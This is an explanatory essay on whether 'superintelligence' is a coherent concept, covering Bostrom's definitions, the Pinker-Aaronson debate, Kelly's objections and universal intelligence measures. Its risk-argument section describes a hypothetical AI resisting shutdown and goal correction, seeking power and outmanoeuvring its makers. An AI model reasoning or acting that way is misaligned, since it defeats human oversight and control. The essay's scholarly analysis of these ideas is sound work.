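# Is Superintelligence a Coherent Concept? Cognitive Science, Philosophy of Mind and the Debate on AI Risk

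## What is superintelligence, and what is in dispute?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms human beings at almost every kind of mental work. Mathematicians, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written about the possibility since the mid-twentieth century, and some of them think that such a machine could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Critics argue that the word "superintelligence" does not refer to anything definite, and that the fear of such a machine depends on a conception of goals based on evolved animals.

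### Definitions

The mathematician Irving John Good described the idea before he had a name for it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would one day use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He wrote that this could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

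The name came a few years later. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. (The volume's copyright date is 1965, which later writers usually cite.) In the central passage, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely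 than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

Most of the present debate uses a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave more than one version of it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. It could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and Bostrom left open whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no single person can, he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

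In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom shortened this to an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of human beings "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). The definition emphasizes breadth. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with a made-up chart of 20 domains, in which a superintelligence beats human performance in 17. The chart also shows a "savant", the paper's name for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, in this case two. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants. Bostrom's definition gives no figure for "greatly" or "virtually all" and does not list the domains.

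*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than Good did. It describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. A machine could surpass the cleverest man, as Good's definition requires, and still get less done than a large research institute. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may therefore simply have different machines in mind.

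Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, explains the practical differences. The outside world would seem very slow to a fast enough mind. A collective does best on work that can be divided into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. For quality, the summary relies on an analogy in which the new intellect would be to people roughly what people are to other animals. Bostrom holds that any of the forms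 could eventually produce the others.

Speed is the easiest of these to make precise. Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeat Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, and a microprocessor running at about two billion cycles a second, though they add that clock speed alone does not determine performance and that the brain does far more in parallel. Quality is harder to make precise. According to the reading-group summary, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one, but it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by any number. Much of the doubt about the concept concerns quality superintelligence, because it has to be "smarter" in a sense that neither speed nor the number of minds can measure. The distinction also matters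 in practice, since Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who propose to make AI safer by restricting its hardware, concede that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

### Agents and goals

None of these definitions mentions what a superintelligence would do. For that the debate uses a further set of terms.

An agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome. A simple example is a chess program, which compares available moves by how likely each is to lead to a win.

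A system's goal is the outcome towards which its behaviour is organized, though whether a real goal requires more than that is in dispute. Writers on the subject distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, a machine could be brilliant and have no aim beyond making paperclips.

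Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that calculates digits of pi would both produce more if nobody switched them off.

Bostrom (2012) sets out both theses in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he defines "intelligence" more narrowly than in his later book, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that someone can have that skill in full and still lack whatever else it takes to be wise or to grasp moral truths, so the existence of such truths would not refute the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* sets out the same thesis but describes "intelligence" as too loaded a word and proposes "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead. Bostrom also limits the thesis,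 since a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Above all, his claim is about what is logically possible, not about which goals engineers are likely to produce.

### The standard argument

With these terms in hand, the usual case for catastrophic risk comes down to four premises.

1. People can build systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
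2. The final goals of such a system need not match what people want or need.
3. Most of the goals it might have would give it reasons to gain power, for instance by staying in operation and acquiring resources.
4. Once it acted on those reasons, people could not correct it or switch it off.

If all four hold, then building such a system could cost humanity control over its own future, and perhaps its existence.

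Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning at more length and show what supports each premise. For the mismatch of goals, they point to the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. This difficulty is the reason to expect a mismatch, since the orthogonality thesis establishes at most that one is possible. Not everybody takes even the possibility seriously. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

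Premise 3 applies instrumental convergence to power, and it also supports premise 4. People who notice that the machine is doing the wrong thing will try to shut it down or change its goals. On this account, the machine has a reason to resist, because either step would frustrate its current goals. Good's intelligence explosion is also relevant here, because a system that can improve itself in rapid cycles may be far beyond its makers, and able to anticipate their countermeasures, before they see the problem. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, identifies the underlying assumption that a system sufficiently more intelligent than its rivals gains what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" and determines what happens to everyone else.

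The four premises cover only part of what people mean by AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the risk these premises describe from accidents and from deliberate misuse, such as a small group using an AI system to design a pathogen. Such misuse requires neither a superintelligence nor a machine with its own goals, and the objections in dispute here do not apply to it.

### Language models as agents

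Good and Bostrom wrote about machines in the abstract, but people now argue mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of a text by feeding it an enormous quantity of human writing and adjusting the numbers after each wrong guess. They then usually train it further on sample answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results, so that its output follows instructions. The model itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the program stops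 the loop. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and others that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

### Boudry's challenge

One dispute is whether arguments about imagined agents apply to systems of this sort. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the people who make these arguments often lack the right training. He wrote *What Does AI Want?* in 2026 in reply to three biologists and AI scholars who had warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI systems that evolve. Boudry grants that speculating about superintelligence requires technical knowledge of machine learning, but he says it also requires knowing what psychologists and biologists have learned about "what it actually means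 for a system to have 'goals' or 'interests.'" Without that knowledge, he argues, people risk projecting their own nature as evolved creatures onto digital systems that do not exist yet.

The challenge combines three claims, and a reader can accept one of them without the others.

One objection is that the word "superintelligence" is ill-defined. Boudry borrows this from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers the term incoherent. *Don't Fear the Reaper* makes a milder complaint, that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. If the objection is right, it applies most directly to premises 1 and 4, since both refer to a system that far exceeds people on some scale. How serious it is depends on whether those premises can be stated without the word.

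Another objection is that the account of goals is naive. Almost all scenarios of AI domination, Boudry writes, assume autonomous agents with unitary goals or drives, as if the target a programmer sets were the same kind of thing as an animal's drives. He uses deception as an example. A moth whose wings imitate something else benefits, or its genes do, because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. A language model, once it is in use, gains nothing comparable from producing a false statement, and in his view it only appears to deceive. This objection bears on premises 2 and 3.

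However, the literature that Boudry criticizes has long warned against projection. Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental traits to something without sufficient evidence that it has them. He notes that an alien, as a product of evolution, might care about food, injury or its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. He argues that an artificial mind would have reason to seek survival and resources because both are useful for almost any goal. Both sides therefore agree that machines need not inherit animal drives, but they disagree about whether planning would produce something like them.

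The remaining claim is that the resulting estimates of risk are distorted. Boudry calls many AI experts psychologically and biologically naive, but he does not conclude that there is no danger. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce systems with drives of their own. To take a made-up example, suppose someone gives each of the four premises a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 6 percent. If that person decides that thinking about animals had inflated their estimate for premise 3, and lowers it to 10 percent, the combined chance drops to a little over 1 percent. Projection can also make the estimate too low, since someone who expects any clever machine to have something like a human conscience will underestimate the chance of premise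 2.

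## What does it mean to call the concept incoherent?

Boudry took the charge of incoherence from Steven Pinker, who defended it in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in June and July 2022. The two of them spent part of that debate working out what the charge was, since people call a concept incoherent for at least four reasons:

- The concept contradicts itself, like "square circle".
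- Its definition is circular. Someone who defines superintelligence as being smarter than people in every way still has to say what "smarter" means.
- It groups together things that have no common mechanism. "Weed" is a word of this sort, because the plants that gardeners call weeds share no special biology.
- It describes something physically impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine.

We could be certain that nobody will ever build a superintelligence only if the concept contradicted itself or described something physically impossible. A circular definition may just need replacing, and a term can refer to real things even if scientists have little use for it, as "weed" does in botany.

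### Pinker's opening argument

Pinker's essay appears in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), along with Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply to it. They were discussing whether larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would eventually amount to "artificial general intelligence", a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Pinker thought the question was probably ill-conceived, because he considered the concept of general intelligence meaningless. (He exempted g, the statistical factor that summarizes why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.)

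He found most definitions either circular or mystical. The mystical ones describe a power to solve any problem, which amounts to omniscience. He wrote that no logician has worked out what an ideal general intelligence would consist of, and even Alan Turing replaced the question with a test of whether a machine can fool an observer.

Pinker suggested defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." On this definition, nothing is intelligent in itself. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. The goal has to come from outside the system, and no physical system knows every law of its world in full detail. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so engineers will produce "just better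 and better gadgets" and never a superintelligence. The idea has a long history in computer science. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that intelligence is meaningless without a frame of reference.

Pinker's conclusion does not follow from his definition. Andrew Gauthier, a reader who commented on the debate, objected that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. The same basketball player can learn both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. Pinker's definition requires anyone who calls a system intelligent to say which goals and environments they mean, but they can name many. In the same discussion, the computer scientist Boaz Barak said he would count a system as a "useful general intelligence" if it could do above-average work in 80 percent of professions, starting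 with those that people can practise remotely. The figure is arbitrary, but Barak's definition is neither circular nor mystical. Another commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, answered the remark about logicians by naming AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is the kind of model that Pinker said nobody had outlined.

### The sped-up Einstein

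Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence either. Instead, he gave the example of a machine that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but would think a thousand times faster. The machine would start with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity ten years later. The machine would do a year of his thinking in just under nine hours and a decade of it in less than four days, so it would have both theories within a week.

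The example assumes that thinking is a form of computation. If it is, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain would think as Einstein did. Aaronson imagined the simulated Einstein in a simulated study, proposing experiments to human physicists and running so fast that a month in the laboratory would last more than eighty years for him. He then added the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all running at the same speed and able to work with thousands of copies of one another. These minds would soon dominate intellectual life, he argued, and people would have little left to do except understand their results and carry them out. If that counts as superintelligence, whether it can be achieved is a question for engineers, not philosophers. Aaronson did not claim to know the answer, and he allowed that all AI progress so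 far might have brought it no closer.

Pinker thought the example merely postponed the definition, and he made three objections to it.

Pinker first pointed to two of Einstein's errors, his views on quantum physics and his claim in the early 1950s that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent just because it could produce such pronouncements in seconds. In his view, a brilliant system does particular things in particular ways, and its brilliance does not carry over to everything else. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, replied that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in all fields, and that finding relativity in a few hours would be enough for him. But Bostrom's definition requires breadth, so a lone Einstein would not meet it, however fast he was. Aaronson's larger company of scientists and artists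 comes much closer to meeting it.

Pinker also argued that speed helps little with exponential problems, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each added element. Suppose that every extra symbol in a scientific theory doubles the number of candidate theories. A searcher who works a thousand times faster can then cover theories only about ten symbols longer in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. In Pinker's view, scientists succeed by looking in the tiny region where true theories are likely to be, which takes a better mind rather than a faster one. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding the right region, and the extra speed is added to that talent. Aaronson had chosen a copy of a real person to avoid assuming an ability that might be impossible.

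Aaronson's answer is convincing for the discoveries Einstein actually made, but less so for what would come next. The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, and expected thousands of mediocre papers. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might produce the great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity in a week, but he saw no basis for confidence about how much more would follow. Einstein spent his later decades on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics, and a faster Einstein might have reached that dead end sooner. Aaronson considered it possible that a thousand years at Einstein's peak would have added little, but he called this a radical position and not a reasonable default.

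A more recent argument about language models supports Pinker's emphasis on quality. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could have come up with them, because that requires inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. If he is right, running such a model faster would not produce an Einstein. His argument does not apply to the simulated brain, since Einstein did come up with those assumptions.

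Pinker's last objection concerned the pace of experiments. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast scientists think, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. Neither Aaronson nor his commenters disputed this, but Araújo argued that faster thinkers could still find theories much sooner from existing data. By his reckoning, the physics that special relativity rests on was complete by 1862, so a fast enough theorist could have found the theory 43 years earlier without any new experiments. It is hard to know in advance how much time faster thinking would save in other sciences. It may save little in medicine, where a trial has to follow patients for years.

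### What Pinker said he meant

The debate resumed in July with Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker explained that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence is not coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable," not that the word is meaningless. People can define it, he wrote, as they can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and they could even recognize one if they saw it.

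Pinker compared the concept with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and Superman's other abilities, and would recognize Superman on meeting him. However, no advanced physiology produces all of these abilities together. Steroids make athletes faster and stronger, but a larger dose doesn't make them fly. Engineers have built flying machines and X-ray machines using different technologies, and the idea of a superpower didn't help them build either. He thought the word "intelligence" misleads people in the same way, by combining search, pattern-matching and many other mechanisms into one imaginary quantity.

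Aaronson was surprised, because he had taken Pinker to mean that nobody could recognize a superintelligence. For Aaronson, a concept is coherent if people would recognize an instance of it. By this standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent though impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. Pinker did not accept the standard, since he could just as well claim that he would recognize a square circle. He then restated his point without relying on physics, writing that superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world" and is a projection of human imagination.

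Aaronson answered with the example of a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the computer and asks why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums, as if a single "superpower" were behind them all. The sceptic would have been wrong, because all these abilities do depend on a single mechanism, the execution of stored instructions. The example shows that very different abilities can have a common basis, but it gives no evidence that the abilities people call intelligence have one.

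Pinker's final comparison was with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. He wrote that nobody sells one because it would be extremely hard to make and of doubtful benefit, not because it is physically impossible. He thought the same of a machine that surpasses people at everything, given how hard it has been to surpass them at driving alone.

Pinker ended by asserting only one of the four charges, that superintelligence has no single underlying mechanism. He allowed that people can define the word, and he never tried to derive a contradiction from it. He mentioned physical impossibility, but he later compared superintelligence to a machine that is possible but not worth building, and even about Superman he wrote only that people will "almost certainly" never meet him. His other remaining claim is a forecast that nobody will build such a machine, which may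 be correct, but calling the concept incoherent adds nothing to it.

### How much the Einstein example answers

The example answers the charge of self-contradiction, because Einstein existed and there is no contradiction in his thinking faster. It also makes circularity less of a problem, since people can agree on a clear case without agreeing on a definition. A version of the scenario could serve as a test. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a committee of experts choose a past scientific breakthrough and give an AI system everything that people knew before it, with all later knowledge removed. The system would then try to make the discovery itself.

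Aaronson's example makes a strong but conditional case that superintelligence is physically possible. Brains are physical objects, so if thinking is computation, some machine could in principle do what Einstein's brain did. The thousandfold speed is a separate assumption about hardware, which Aaronson did not defend.

The example doesn't show that intelligence has a single mechanism, since a simulated brain would contain whatever mix of mechanisms the original had. This hardly matters for the risk argument, because a thousand fast scientists would be just as hard to outwit if their abilities relied on separate mechanisms.

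A larger gap is that the example covers only two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. One fast Einstein is a speed superintelligence and a crowd of them is a collective one, but neither is a mind of higher quality than any human one. Aaronson defined such a mind by analogy, as one that stands to von Neumann as von Neumann stood to an average person, and he appealed to human evolution to show that it is possible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited supply of energy all restricted the size of the brain, and a talent for algebraic number theory gave our ancestors no advantage. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post on the same question, adds that the neurons of the cortex are already close to the size below which they start to fire at random. These facts make it unlikely that human brains are the best possible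 thinking machines, but we can't tell from them how much better another design could be.

### Kelly's five objections

Five years earlier, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had made a broader attack in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), calling superhuman AI a myth and giving five objections. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five were true, because it only has to outperform people.

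The best-known argument is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. The Princeton reply compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and hitting. Every professional center fielder is better than its author at all three, and therefore better at the position. A reader objected that people know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence.

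In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell agrees with Kelly that comparing the intelligence of a Go program with that of a search engine is meaningless. But he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. An advantage in the abilities that decide a conflict is enough to give one side power over the other, however they compare on other dimensions. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* agrees with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions, but still finds the concept useful. It argues that any reduction of general intelligence to one quantity is arbitrary, and defines general intelligence as the ability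 to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies this kind of objection by applying it to size. The parody concludes that no machine can be larger than a person, because "human-level largeness" could refer to height, weight or volume. This shows that having many measures does not make a comparison meaningless. The parody is less helpful on whether machines will surpass people, because a lorry exceeds a person on all the usual measures of size, whereas Kelly claims that no machine will exceed people on all measures of thinking.

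His next objection is that human minds are specialized for human survival and AI will be specialized too, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a machine that does everything will do nothing very well. *There are no free lunches* accepts the trade-offs but denies that they favour people. Much of the brain's capacity evolved for staying alive and getting along with a group, and a machine could give up those abilities first. People who are good at one mental skill also tend to be good at others, which one would not expect if each skill came at the expense of the rest.

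Kelly's objection about time and memory challenges the idea of a sped-up Einstein. Any computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited time and memory, but no real computer has either. Kelly argued that human-like thought will run at a practical speed only on something very like human tissue. If so, a simulated Einstein might be a thousand times slower than the original. But Kelly gave no figures, and the objection applies only to copies of human brains. Aaronson did not expect AI to work by copying brains, just as aircraft do not fly by flapping their wings.

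Kelly also found no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit, or that its limit is above the human level. Russell listed the argument that intelligence cannot be infinite among those that hardly deserve a refutation. A superintelligence only has to exceed people, so a finite limit well above the human level would not rule it out. Kelly's suggestion that the limit might be the human level is a better argument, but the constraints on the brain's size and energy use count against it. Kelly's further claim that AI was not improving exponentially concerned the speed of progress as of 2017.

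The remaining objection is to what Kelly called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody will cure cancer just by reading everything about it and thinking hard, because experiments on cells take time. Pinker makes the same point about the pace of science, and it is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform the world overnight. It does not show that such a machine could not exist, or that it could not become dangerous more slowly. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery significantly.

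Kelly conceded at the end that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is "greater than zero". Like Pinker, he compared it with Superman, who might exist somewhere in the universe but probably does not. A meaningless concept cannot have a probability, so both writers ended up making a forecast.

### "Super-equipped" intelligence

A proposal from 2026 is to keep the idea of superintelligent machines but call them "super-equipped intelligence", on the grounds that this term is more accurate. According to this argument, when researchers explain what they mean by superintelligence, they describe faster processing, more memory and instant sharing of knowledge between copies. These are better equipment for familiar kinds of thinking, just as a dragster is faster than a bicycle but still moves on wheels.

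The proposal rests on a theory that intelligence consists of exactly eight ways of resolving conflicts between incomplete information, limited resources and incompatible demands. On this theory, a system that has all eight working well can get faster and broader, but there is no ninth way for it to discover. The case for a ceiling also includes a test, under which a result that a machine could not explain even in principle to people with enough time and background would count as noise, not intelligence.

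The best reply comes from Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which he calls "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented" in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes. The definition sets a level of performance and does not require a new kind of thinking. A super-equipped mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains therefore qualifies, and his speed superintelligence is an obvious example. The proposal conflicts with his account only over quality superintelligence. On that point it depends entirely on the eight-part theory, and the main support for the theory is that a ninth way is hard to imagine.

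Passing the test of explanation gives little assurance that a machine is safe, either. A machine might make a decision in a second that an expert could understand only after ten years of study. That decision would pass the test, but nobody could have checked it in time. The proposal describes the danger from such machines as ordinary malfunction at enormous speed and scale, and it recommends studying how reasoning goes wrong in people and in present systems. That may be good advice, but it applies whether or not the machines are called superintelligent.

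### Pinker's expectations and later AI systems

Some of the remarks in Pinker's 2022 letters about what AI systems could do have aged badly. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He was describing 2022 and not strictly making a prediction, but he attributed this to a lasting defect, which was that such programs have no way of representing what a person intends. People now routinely use language models for all three purposes. Developers have since trained the models to follow instructions, but they did not add the explicit representation of intentions that Pinker thought was missing.

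In July Pinker wrote that AI appeared to be years if not decades from surpassing people at driving. Aaronson thought that driverless taxis within a single well-mapped city were already almost as safe as human drivers, and such taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Decades looks too pessimistic, at least for this limited kind of driving.

He also doubted that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders. The record is mixed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini reach gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will keep combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field.

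Pinker's conceptual point did not depend on models making blunders. He wrote in his first letter that even a model free of them would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence. A language model that does many things well may still do them through many separate mechanisms inside one network. Pinker also drew a prediction from his point. He expected a series of gadgets, each built for one purpose, and asked who would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter. That prediction has held up less well, because developers have since found it worthwhile to sell a single model that translates, writes programs and solves mathematical problems.

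## Can intelligence be ranked on one scale above the human level?

Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Other researchers accept this but try to combine all those intelligences into one number. Computer scientists have tried to average a system's performance over every possible environment, and psychologists have looked for patterns in test scores. If they succeeded, a superintelligence would be a system whose number is far above any person's.

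### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious formula comes from the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This differs from Pinker's definition mainly in requiring many environments at once. As a formula, it reads:

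Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action it returns an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
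- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Goals have no symbol of their own because the environment contains them. In chess, for example, the agent receives a reward for winning.

The weights favor simple explanations. Legg and Hutter give the example of an IQ question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and an agent with the same preference tends to do well in the environments that carry the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, supports tying intelligence to good decisions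 in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity as a justification for the weights.

The formula ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best ones scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal learning agent, gets the highest possible score.

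People are harder to place on the scale because much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would do, and they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. Until we know where people are on the scale, we can't use it to tell whether a machine is above them.

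### The choice of reference machine

Another problem is that a program's length depends on its language. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. This is much like choosing a programming language. An environment that takes a few bits to describe on one machine may take many more on another.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that only two environments count, a maze and a card game, and that their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent Q earns 0.5 and 1. P scores about 0.116 and Q about 0.094, so P ranks higher. On another machine, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game 3. P now scores about 0.041 and Q about 0.141, so Q ranks higher, although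 neither agent has changed.

The lengths can differ only by a limited amount, because adding a translator to a program written for one machine lets it run on another. The change in K is therefore never larger than the length of the translator. For a system that only makes predictions, this means a bad choice of machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. The limit is less helpful for a measure of intelligence, because a translator of 20 bits can change the weight of an environment by a factor of about a million.

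Legg and Hutter knew about the problem but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how large it can be. Leike and Hutter take AIXI with one reference machine, look at its first action, and describe an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then switch to weights that give this environment, say, 99.9 percent of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. They can use a similar method to bring an agent that does nothing as close as they like to the highest possible score. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

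The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But excluding them would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one that works. One could require that a machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that one would then have to choose the standard machine.

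Not every ranking is arbitrary. According to Legg and Hutter, the order of their simple agents hardly changes between natural choices of machine, so the crude learner will normally rank above Deep Blue. But mathematics alone doesn't determine which environments matter most, and that choice can decide the ranking of agents with different strengths.

### No free lunch

If we avoid the choice of weights by counting every possible problem equally, no system is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search methods in their no-free-lunch theorems. They showed that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

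Suppose, for example, that a program receives two binary digits and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. A program that repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. A program that always guesses the opposite of the second digit is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, both programs are right half the time. No rule can do better, because each pair of opening digits is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1.

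Now suppose that repetition is common. The sequences 000 and 111 each come up a quarter of the time, and each of the other six comes up a twelfth of the time. The program that repeats the second digit is now right two-thirds of the time, and the other program is right only a third of the time.

Legg and Hutter used this point to answer critics who thought the theorems made universal intelligence impossible. The theorems require all problems to be equally likely, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight. The same answer applies to the real world, which is full of regularities. Unsupported objects, for example, fall today as they did yesterday. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than random guessing, so anyone who uses the theorems to argue that machines can't be smarter than people would also have to accept that people are no smarter than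 a random guesser.

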